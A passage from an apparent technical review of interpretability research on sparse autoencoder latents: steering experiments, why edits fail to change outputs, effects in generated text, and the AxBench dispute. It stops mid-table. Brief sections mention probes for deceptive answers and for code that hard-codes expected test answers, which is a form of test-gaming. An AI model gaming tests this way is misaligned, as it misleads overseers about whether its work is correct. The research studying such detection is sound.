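Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a more dramatic interaction, again in sampled text. They used the disclaimer latent and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder", whose decoder directions are nearly perpendicular. Subtracting any one direction at a strength of 500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions readable. Subtracting all three at once, each at that strength, produced text in the format of a recipe but filled with invented codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

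The joint edit is also nearly twice as long as each single edit, so it needs a comparison of equal size:

| Edit | Length | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|---|
| The three latents together | 955 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy latent alone | 1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | 1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three latents | about 950 | 0 of 360 |

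The gap between 9.7% and 0.25% is too large to be chance, and on inspection only one of the six random cases looked like a real placeholder. The edit's direction therefore matters, not just its length. The evidence that the combination matters is weaker, because the confidence interval for the three latents together slightly overlaps the one for the philosophy latent alone.

The other edits also damaged some answers. The check for broken text flagged 8.5% of answers after random edits and 8–54% after edits to the other sets of three, compared with 4.2% for the original three. The 7 and the 6 count only answers with placeholder codes, a distinctive kind of damage, so they are not total counts of damaged answers.

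In the other two models, a longer edit to one latent could also produce much of the joint edit's effect. In Gemma, adding three directions at 200 each broke 58.3% of the recipes and instructions, while random edits of the same total length broke 1.7%. Adding a single latent's direction broke none at 200 but 38.9% at 400, an edit somewhat longer than the joint one. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three latents together broke 20.8% and subtracting one latent at the same total length broke 12.5%, a difference that chance could explain. Random edits of that length broke none.

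The experiment does not establish Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conclusion that the model needs at least one of the three directions to fill a text with meaningful content. The philosophy latent's average activation was only about 12 higher on introspective answers than on recipes and instructions. If the decoder vectors have a length of about one, subtracting 500 does far more than remove the latent's contribution, because it makes that contribution large and negative. Ablating all three latents at their natural activations would test whether recipes depend on them.

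### When the model trains further

Developers often keep training a model after someone has built a sparse autoencoder for it. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case in which a model trains on its own writing. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds of about 5 million tokens each, each time on text generated by the previous round's model. A control copy trained on the same amount of ordinary text. They then applied the original autoencoders to each new version, either unchanged or refitted to the new activations.

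The unchanged autoencoders fitted the self-trained Pythia worse with every round, relative to the control. Reconstruction errors and the gap in the number of active latents both grew. In Gemma, the damage increased with depth. Layer 5 hardly changed, layer 12 drifted moderately, and layer 19 drifted most. Refitting restored most of the reconstruction quality in both models.

In Pythia, however, refitting did not restore the usefulness of individual latents. Probes limited to the best one, two or five latents still recognised topics or languages less well than in the control, while probes using every latent did about as well as before. The information was still present but spread across more latents. Gemma showed no such lasting loss.

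Good reconstruction constrains the space that a set of latents covers more than it constrains each latent's direction. Suppose two latents have perpendicular decoder directions, and the first carries all the information about a property. Turning both directions by 45 degrees leaves every reconstruction of this pair unchanged, but each latent now carries part of the property. Using a single latent to move the activation by 1 along the first latent's original direction then takes a dose of 1.41, and also moves the activation by 1 at right angles to that direction. At the old dose, editing one latent would have a weaker effect and cause a new off-target change.

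Gupte and colleagues also tested edits without generating text. One test adapted Marks and colleagues' experiment with biographies, in which ablating latents for a misleading cue improved a classifier. After five rounds in Pythia, the ablation worked less well than in the control for most of the numbers of latents tested, and refitting did not reliably help. In another test, they ablated the latents for one category and checked whether only that category's probe got worse. The difference from the control stayed near zero or changed sign, so the loss of concentration in single latents did not make every kind of edit less effective.

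Because every result is a difference from the control, the study does not show how much ordinary further training worsens an autoencoder's fit to the model. Each model also went through the five rounds only once. The fit matters for published steering results because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen applied Qwen and Gemma autoencoders from base models to the chat versions. Their Llama autoencoder came from the chat model, and raising its main latent to the largest standard dose left the variety of words slightly above normal. This is consistent with a matching autoencoder giving cleaner edits, but one latent in a different and larger model is not enough to confirm it.

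## Why an internal change may not reach the output

An edit can change a model's activations without changing its output for several reasons, and each needs its own test. Before looking for the reason, an experimenter should check that the edit could have changed the output. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment that failed this check. The researchers pushed a model's layer-20 activations towards a different answer, using an edit 40% as long as the activation. To test the method, they also applied the edit at the position where the model gives its answer, since a working edit should have had an effect there. None of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information they had tried to edit.

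### Later layers do not read the direction

A latent has no effect if nothing after it uses its decoder direction. Gradients show how close a real direction comes to this. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, so that a small edit δ changes the logits by about Jδ. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, write the resulting change in the probability of a concept's tokens as a product:

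change ≈ σ(Jδ) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jδ)

Here r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its probability. The first factor, capacity, is how much the edit moves the logits relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, is how easily the concept's probability can move in this context. The third, alignment, is whether the logits that rise belong to the concept's tokens.

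In the earlier two-token example, the edit added 3 and 4 to the logits of tokens with probabilities 0.881 and 0.119. For the first token, both standard deviations are 0.324 and the correlation is −1, so their product is −0.105, which equals the attribution. The edit that added 3.54 to both logits has a capacity of zero.

Shafran and Geva found that capacity in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions varied with the context. Other directions still have some effect. Directions computed from the difference between texts with and without a concept had only 90% more capacity than random ones.

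Tests of difference directions and linear probes did not include autoencoder latents, but one result bears on latents too. Probes restricted to 128 high-capacity directions detected concepts with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for unrestricted probes. A concept can therefore be readable both from directions that affect the output and from directions that hardly affect it, so an accurate label for a latent does not show which kind of direction the latent has.

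PolarBERT, a particle physics model, is an unusually clear example of a model with latents that its output does not use. It processes light pulses from the IceCube neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice and summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers. An output head then predicts the neutrino's direction from that vector alone. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) found latents for an event's brightness, data quality and geometry, and confirmed the labels on new events.

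Removing or overwriting these latents, one at a time or in families, left the predicted direction almost unchanged. Replacing the whole vector with its average moved the prediction by 56 degrees on average, so an ineffective method doesn't explain the result. Replacing the vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the prediction by only 0.65 degrees, so a poor dictionary doesn't explain it either. The researchers then trained another head on the same vector to predict the size of the direction error, and that head did depend on the latents for bright events with clean data. A latent that has no effect on one later computation can therefore still affect another.

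Whether later steps use the information in a vector can also depend on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions changed the prediction, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at these positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction.

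### Latents that a truth probe reads

Tiwari and colleagues' experiment with deceptive instructions shows a partial version of this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Their probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They ranked the 16,384 latents at layer 20 by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe, and again by the average size of the gradient of the True/False margin. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

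Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe moved its score more than ablating latents that ranked high on both lists, but flipped fewer answers, 6% compared with 13%. Tiwari and colleagues also compared sets of 16 latents chosen in other ways, averaging over five samples of statements:

| How they chose the 16 latents | Shift in the probe's score | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 39.9% | 17.6% |
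| High on both rankings | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 16.4% | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The size of the edit does not explain the difference between the second and third rows. The latents most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, while those high on both rankings made up only 5.7%.

The set in the first row shifted the probe most and also flipped the most answers, which complicates the conclusion that decodability is not causality. Unlike the third row, the first row accounts for how active each latent is. Ablation removes z·d, so ablating a well-aligned latent with a small activation z changes little. The gradient ranking also leaves out the activation, whereas attribution for an ablation would multiply the gradient by it. Part of the dissociation may therefore come from the two rankings and not from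 a difference between what the probe uses and what the model uses.

The gap between the two groups of latents was also smaller on new data. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating latents high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only latents and 1.0% for random latents, so the model does use the probe-only latents to some extent.

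The ablation mostly removed support for the answer "True", whether or not the statement was true. Of 90 flips among 800 statements, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The flips are therefore not evidence that the model became honest.

The effects of editing several latents together can also cancel out. As the researchers ablated more of the latents that ranked high on both lists, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 latents, then fell to 10% at 126. Ablating the last 30 moved the margin the other way. An experimenter who tested only the full group of 126 would have missed most of the effect.

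### Later layers damp small edits

Later layers may read a direction but hardly respond to an edit along it until the edit reaches a certain size. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described these activation plateaus in GPT-2. As they gradually pushed an early activation in one direction, the distance between the edited and unedited activations at the end of the network grew slowly at first, then sharply.

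Giglemiani and colleagues found that the plateaus were clearest around activations the model produces itself. They were weaker around random points with the same mean and covariance, and around activations assembled from autoencoder latents, even when the latents were chosen to imitate the sparsity and angles of a real set. A model's output may therefore be more sensitive to further changes once an edit has replaced much of an activation.

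The regions of activation space where the output barely changes can be large. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in small steps from its value on "The house at the end of the street was very" to its value on "The house at the end of the street was in". The output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped partway along, and then stayed close to the second's. But the output changed at a nearly constant rate between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". The jumps were absent in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size.

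One explanation is that the model suppresses small edits as it does interference between concepts that overlap in superposition. Theoretical work predicts that a network computing with such concepts must suppress this interference while still responding to the concepts themselves. An edit along a direction the model uses should therefore begin to change the output at a smaller size than an edit along an arbitrary direction.

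Early tests of this prediction on autoencoder latents gave mixed results. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, added the directions of inactive latents to GPT-2's activations and measured the KL divergence of the output. All the sets of latents had more effect than uniformly random directions, but this is a weak baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Compared with random directions that followed this variation, latents from the sparser autoencoders had more effect and those from the denser ones had less.

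In 2026 researchers made a more direct comparison in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. They rotated an early activation h by an angle α towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant:

h(α) = cos α × h + sin α × ‖h‖ × u

Here u is the part of the chosen direction at right angles to h, scaled to length one. Since the rotation doesn't change the length of h, normalisation in later layers cannot account for the effect. The researchers recorded the distance between the rotated and original runs at the second-to-last layer.

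The experiment used three kinds of direction. Difference-of-means directions were the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a matched set, such as the same sentences in Mandarin and in English. The autoencoder directions were those of the ten latents most active on each prompt. The random directions were differences between activations on unrelated texts.

The difference-of-means directions produced a strong response at much smaller angles than the others. The autoencoder latents mostly behaved like the random directions. The result was the same whether the latents were chosen at random or because they were active on the opposite kind of prompt. It also held when the researchers used KL divergence, and when they added the direction without fixing the activation's length.

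They took this as evidence that the latents are not the variables the model computes with. Another possible explanation is that activations rarely change along one latent's direction alone. A switch from English to Mandarin changes many latents together, and the difference between the mean activations for the two languages captures that combination. In that case, each latent could still be part of what the model uses. The experiment also covered only early layers, where the plateaus are strongest.

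A larger study then found a way in which latents do differ from random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. Suppose either direction alone ends the plateau at size 1. They fitted the amounts x and y at which a mixture ends it to the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and an edit that mixes the two directions ends the plateau at the same total size as an edit along either direction alone. If p is above 2, a mixed edit must be larger to end the plateau, which suggests that the model responds specially to the unmixed directions. The last column below gives this total size for an equal mixture, which is 2 to the power (1/2 − 1/p).

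| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average p (95% interval) | Extra size for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Most active autoencoder latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Averaged differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

This result is consistent with the rotation experiment because the exponent compares latents with mixtures of latents, not with random directions. A latent can therefore need as large an angle as a random direction and still have an exponent above 2. But the effect is small, and the latents came from one autoencoder at one layer.

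The values would fit latents that only approximate the model's real variables. In a small artificial network with known variables, the true directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. But a high exponent is not enough to identify a variable. In preliminary searches, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions that had high exponents but did not otherwise behave like variables.

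They also discuss explanations of plateaus that do not involve correcting interference. Training may have made the model robust to small changes, or natural activations may lie on a curved surface within activation space, and later layers may move a slightly displaced activation back onto it. Either would make small edits ineffective, even if the model has no fixed list of directions to protect.

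An edit may have little effect because the activation is on a plateau, where small changes barely affect later layers, or because later layers don't use the edited direction. Increasing the edit's strength step by step distinguishes the two, because the response eventually rises if the cause is a plateau but stays flat if the direction is unused. The response should be measured as the distance between the edited and unedited activations at a later layer, rather than as KL divergence. For small edits, KL divergence grows with the square of the edit's strength, so its curve starts flat even if the layers respond in exact proportion to the edit.

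### Layers that cancel each other's contributions

A later layer can also remove a change made in an earlier one. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern developed during pretraining in the three models with public training checkpoints.

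Opposing contributions could have a common cause, so the researchers scaled one layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size and ran the next layer. The larger the contribution, the more the next layer opposed it, in roughly linear fashion. They then used the next layer's derivatives to estimate its response to a small change in each direction. If the layer adds λ times the change, then a change δ becomes

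δ + λδ = (1 + λ)δ

In layers that opposed the previous layer, λ for the strongest directions clustered around −1 and 0.5. These layers therefore cancelled some of those directions completely and strengthened others by half.

Two edits that leave the output unchanged can have different effects inside the network, which an experimenter can detect by recording what each layer adds to the residual stream. If no later layer reads the edited direction, the layers add the same vectors as before and the edit δ stays in the stream. If a later layer cancels the edit, the vector that layer adds changes by −δ, which removes the edit from the stream.

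Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write candidates for hundreds, thousands and millions. They did not test this idea, but if it is right, some latents represent candidates that the next layer will remove, and editing them at natural strengths may do little. They also suggest that steering needs very large doses because it has to exceed what the next layer can correct. The correction does weaken once a contribution is more than twice its normal size, but they did not edit autoencoder latents.

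### Other components compensate

When researchers ablate a component, later components often partly compensate, an effect called self-repair. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the attention heads that copy a name makes backup heads contribute more to the right answer. The change in output then understates how much the model normally relies on the ablated component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate in self-repair were already at work before the ablation. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a logit margin and a later component always subtracts half of what the neuron adds, for a net contribution of 2. Ablating the neuron removes both the 4 and the subtraction, so the margin falls by only 2 even though the later component follows the same rule as before.

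To test this, they studied true-or-false judgements in four instruction-tuned models. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between "True" and "False". The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their value on a statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. They call the position λ, with 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite value. At each step they measured the contribution E of 81 later components to the margin and fitted a straight line:

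E(λ) = E₀ + γλ

Lines fitted to the components' contributions at three positions also predicted those at two others well. A component that switched on only after damage would instead have stayed flat and then risen. The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 components. It was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more to the correct answer as the neurons' signal weakened. One in Gemma-2-9B counted against the correct answer in the unedited model and counted toward it once the edit was strong enough.

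Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output directions promote or suppress words about truth, so the high share of negative slopes is not typical of all components. They also studied only one task, using neurons and other directions from the models' weights. It is not yet known whether autoencoder latents have similar counterweights.

Their scale also shows how much an ablation can overshoot. Suppose a unit has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 2, so λ is the activation minus 2. Setting the unit to zero gives λ = −2, well past the false statement's value of −1. Mean-ablation can also overshoot if the two activations are close together and far from the mean.

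An experimenter can find out which components compensate by cutting the path between the edited component and a suspected one. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) did this in Pythia-410M with heads that retrieve information from the prompt. Backup heads contributed more when these retrieval heads were ablated entirely, but not when the retrieval heads' output was removed only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads were therefore not responding to that missing input alone. Heads that normally suppress copied words did respond to the cut. A similar test for a latent is to edit it while holding a later component at its unedited output. If the edit's effect grows, the component was compensating.

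### The same information is held elsewhere

An ablation can also fail because the model already has another copy of the information, so no later component has to change. Several latents may carry the same information, which is one reason Hoang and colleagues ablated latents in groups. To estimate how much of the information their selected latents missed, Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction from the activation. This flipped 18.1% of answers, compared with 12.1% for the 16 latents that ranked high on both lists.

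The model may also hold a copy of the edited information in the part of the activation that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Tiwari and colleagues used a probe that distinguishes correct code from code that hard-codes the expected test answers. The autoencoder's reconstruction contributed 26% of the probe's margin, and the reconstruction error contributed the other 74%. Ablating the 50 latents that contributed most to the probe flipped 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the full activation.

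The ablation preserved the reconstruction error, which contained most of the information the probe used. Checking for this before editing takes little compute and can be done by applying the probe separately to the reconstruction and the error.

### The readout misses the change

Sometimes the output changes, but the chosen readout doesn't show it. A count of flipped answers, for example, misses any change that does not reverse the sign of the margin. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, ablating the same 16 latents flipped 24.3% of answers about Spanish–English translations and none about classes of animals. They attribute the lack of flips on the animal questions to a larger initial margin. Reporting the change in margin would show whether the edit had a similar effect on both kinds of question.

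A change can also be hard to see in probabilities, because a moderate rise in a very unlikely token's logit barely changes its probability. Shafran and Geva's responsiveness factor measures this effect. At doses that left generated text mostly fluent, they found that about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions gave a similar result, so the limit comes mainly from the context. An unlikely token's log-probability would still show the change.

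Shafran and Geva also tested how much each factor matters by comparing cases in its top and bottom quarters, using 16,000 passages and 50 concepts. Low capacity reduced an edit's effect on the concept's probability by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that an edit along a concept's direction made the concept less likely. The average effect over many prompts can therefore be close to zero even if the edit strongly affects individual prompts.

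The effect may also appear at a later position. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva estimated how adding a direction for "green" at different positions would change the probability of "green" at the end. The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large when the direction was added at the word "green", seven positions before the end, as when it was added at the final position. The final position had the higher capacity, but the direction's alignment was 0.88 at the earlier word and 0.14 at the final position. An experimenter who looked only at the prediction right after "green" could easily miss this effect, because a full stop is likely there with or without the edit.

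The remedy is to add up the effects over the positions and questions where the latent's label predicts an effect. There may still be no detectable effect, as when Hanna and Mueller's edits to grammatical latents barely changed the model's answers to questions about the sentence.

### Large doses can succeed for the wrong reason

Plateaus and corrections both give experimenters a reason to strengthen an edit after a null result. But a strong enough edit can change the output through a route that the model never uses on ordinary text.

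Suppose the "plural subject" latent never exceeds 8 on natural text. A later neuron computes max(0, z − 10), where z is the latent's activation, and adds the result to the logit of "are". This neuron is always off on natural text. Clamping the latent to 20 switches it on and adds 10 to the logit. The output changes as expected from the label, but through a neuron that plays no part in how the model normally chooses between "is" and "are". The dose curve is flat up to 10 and then rises, so it looks like the end of a plateau.

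*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit produce activations outside the model's natural range. This is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour, as with the neuron above. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is difficult to detect because, in a real network, nobody knows in advance which edits succeed for the right reason.

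Researchers can measure how far an edit moves the activations, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did for Gemma 3. The edited activations had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For pairs of natural activations at the same positions, the middle 90% of cosines ranged from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The edited lengths are within the natural range, but the cosines may not be, since a cosine above 0.99 can still be below 0.997. The comparison between positions is more convincing. Edits at other positions moved the activations about as far without having the same effect, so distance alone cannot explain the effect.

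The safest evidence about a latent comes from setting it to values it takes on real text, either by ablating it where it is active or by patching in its value from another prompt. Even then, the new value may not naturally occur with the rest of the activation. If an effect appears only above the latent's largest natural activation, the direction can control the output at that strength, but this is not evidence that the model normally uses the latent as its label suggests.

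## Whether forward-pass effects carry over to generated text

A model generates an answer over many forward passes, each on a slightly longer input. An edit may shift the probabilities in one pass without ever changing a word, but a barely detectable effect in each pass may still change most answers. Most tests of whether editing latents can control a model use generated text, and researchers disagree about how well the edits work in those tests.

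### What generation adds

In a single forward pass, the edit acts once. During generation, the program usually applies it again at every step, including to the tokens that the model has just written. If P gives the unedited probabilities and P′ the edited ones, the edit changes the log-probability of a text y₁y₂…yₙ after a prompt x by

log P′(y | x) − log P(y | x) = Σ log [P′(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

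where the sum runs over all n tokens. Small shifts in the same direction therefore accumulate. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of turning to baseball at each token, and an edit raises this to 1%. The KL divergence at each step is only about 0.007 nats. But over 128 tokens, the chance of at least one turn to baseball rises from 12% to 72% if the steps are independent. Greedy decoding would hide the same edit completely, because it never picks a token with a probability of 1% when a likelier one is available.

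The text a model generates also becomes part of its input. Jørgensen and Hansen raised a latent that they had matched to ornithology and asked Gemma-2-9B for the history of Walt Disney. The model generated an answer saying that Disney started life as a plain, mousy-looking bird and grew up among finches and sparrows in Argentina. Once the answer has called Disney a bird, an unedited model would probably continue writing about birds too. To separate the edit from this feedback, an experimenter can compute the probability of each token in the generated text with the edit switched off. If the later tokens are nearly as probable without the edit, the earlier text is enough to sustain the topic.

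Feedback can also turn a mild disturbance into a breakdown of the output. When Jørgensen and Hansen raised a latent matched to "training" and asked for a picture of a house made of text characters, the model built it mostly from the word "hypertrophy". Language models readily continue patterns in their input, so each repetition makes the next one more likely, an effect that a single forward pass on the prompt can't show.

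An edit that changes the generated text must have changed the probabilities in at least one forward pass, but not necessarily the one the experimenter measured. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with two transcoder features, both active on the word "green". Suppressing one of them changed Claude's answer to "What is the color of grass?" from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing the other did not change that answer, but it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Someone who tested the second feature only on the question about grass would miss its effect on any longer answer that included a colour code.

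A forward-pass effect does not guarantee the intended text either. The shift may be too small to change which tokens the decoding rule selects, or a stronger edit may produce different text altogether. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a single trained vector steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths.

### Measuring an edit by the text it produced

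*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) measures an edit's effects in generated text. Its method, SAE-TS, generates text with an edit applied, passes that text back through the autoencoder, and records which latents are more active than on text generated without the edit. It then looks for an edit that raises the desired latent while changing the others as little as possible.

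Unlike reading a later layer's latents during the edited forward pass, this re-encoding captures everything that accumulates during generation and describes it as topics and styles that a reader would notice. But it misses any internal change that never affects the text, and it can't distinguish a latent that the edit promoted directly from one that became active only because an earlier sentence changed the subject. It is therefore a good way to choose an edit for its effect on writing, but poorly suited to finding out how the model processed the prompt.

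### Latents against prompts and fine-tuning

The dispute over whether latents are useful began in January 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well generated text includes a concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, taken from the public labels of the models' own latents. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions in up to 128 tokens each. The researchers tried 14 strengths of each edit, chose the best on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five.

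The competing methods had 144 labelled examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. The table gives scores for some of the methods, averaged over the four layers, on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect the concept and to steer | 0.543 |
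| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its public label | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the latents. The difference of means, which simply subtracts one average from another, also scored higher on average, but it beat the latent on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half.

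The last two rows bear on whether directions that detect a concept well also steer well. Wu and colleagues also measured detection, as the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Linear probes scored 0.940 but were among the worst methods for steering. Choosing latents with the labelled examples instead of the public labels raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. A latent that reliably detects a concept may therefore be no better than another at producing it.

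Making the edits stronger did not solve the problem, because larger edits lowered the rating for following the instruction for every method. In the earlier layers, the rating for including the concept also fell again once the edit became too strong.

Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the latents' poor result to the labels. A language model wrote the labels, and they tend to name single words instead of broader ideas. If a label is wrong, the benchmark penalises the latent for failing to produce something it never represented.

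### What the rebuttal changed

In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published what they call a partial rebuttal. They matched latents to Stack Exchange tags, which brought steering close to the benchmark's LoRA score. They also changed the procedure by clamping latents instead of adding their directions, using much sparser autoencoders, and choosing the strength for each latent using 20 instructions.

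These procedural changes probably don't explain much of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random latents with their public labels, the scores largely agreed with the original ones. Sparsity made little difference either. Jørgensen and Hansen also say the original benchmark used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so the two studies differ less on this point than the rebuttal suggests.

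The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because LoRA's score comes from the original benchmark, whose concepts were different and often more awkward. Prompting improved clearly on the new, simpler labels, and LoRA might have improved too if Jørgensen and Hansen had retrained it on them.

The two studies also test different things. AxBench requires every method to produce each concept on a list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches between latents and tags. Their result shows that a dictionary contains latents that steer well and that researchers can find them using human tags, but not that it has such a latent for every concept an operator might want. They also couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public autoencoders.

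Prompting still scored higher overall, but steering with latents had closed most of the gap on the rating for including the concept. The remaining gap came largely from the ratings for fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production. They see more value in it as a research tool, because a successful edit can help confirm that a latent's label doesn't just reflect peculiarities of the texts used to find it.

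### What a steering score leaves out

The benchmark combines its ratings for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F), each 0, 1 or 2, as a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. This makes sense for an operator, who has no use for a fluent answer to the wrong question. It makes the score a poor test of whether an edit changed how the model processed its input, as some of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples show:

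| Latent raised | Request | Answer | C, I, F | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | How to say "good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then advice to drink responsibly | 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| China | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Spain | A code block containing an example of a code block | Code with a comment and message in Spanish | 0, 0, 2 | 0 |

The alcohol latent scored highest, but the model answered the question normally and then added an unrelated warning. With the China latent, the model answered as though the question had been about Beijing. That is closer to a change in how it processed the input, but the score is zero because the answer doesn't address Montgomery. We can't tell from the text alone whether processing changed, since the edit may just have promoted words about China from the first token onwards. Measuring attention to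 "Montgomery" or probing for the city in later layers would help distinguish these explanations.

The Spain latent's zero for concept is also questionable, and the story of Walt Disney as a bird received a zero for ornithology. Jørgensen and Hansen found several similar zeros for text that was close to the label or even matched it. In a small trial they ran, Danish students tended to be more generous than a language model on some ratings, but they found no clear evidence that the model favours one steering method over another.

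### Label quality across 90 autoencoders

If bad labels caused the low scores, autoencoders with better labels should steer better. Wang and colleagues tested this on 90 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents, covering five architectures and six sparsity levels in each of three models. They sampled 100 latents per autoencoder and scored text generated at six steering strengths, using a smaller version of the AxBench procedure.

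The rank correlation between label quality and steering was 0.30 overall, but it varied widely with sparsity. Among the 15 autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token, it was 0.54, so the autoencoder with better labels also steered better in roughly 77% of pairs. With about 160 or 320 active latents it was 0.18, and with 520 it was −0.22, which chance could explain. Label quality therefore predicts steering better in sparser autoencoders. This is compatible with Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that sparsity had little effect on how well latents steered, since they did not measure how closely steering followed label quality.

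Wang and colleagues' method for selecting latents, by how much an edit changes the model's confidence in its next tokens, is a direct test of whether a forward-pass measurement can predict success in generated text. The average steering scores were:

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

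Latents selected by either forward-pass measurement steered much better than average. Selecting by change in confidence did better than selecting by output score in all three models, but these averages imply an advantage of about 30%, well below the 52.5% that the study reports as its main result. The larger figure may come from averaging the percentage gains of individual autoencoders, which can be very large when the starting score is low.

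The correlation of about zero after selection is between label quality and the percentage gain from selecting latents, not between label quality and the steering score afterwards. An autoencoder that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this result does not show that label quality stops mattering among the best latents.

### Edits with partly random autoencoders

Even an edit that changes the text as intended may be weak evidence that the autoencoder has found anything real in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. They then ran the RAVEL patching test and judged the edits by the model's completions.

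The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders, a variant of TopK that sets the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens:

| Autoencoder | What the researchers constrained | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.72–0.74 |
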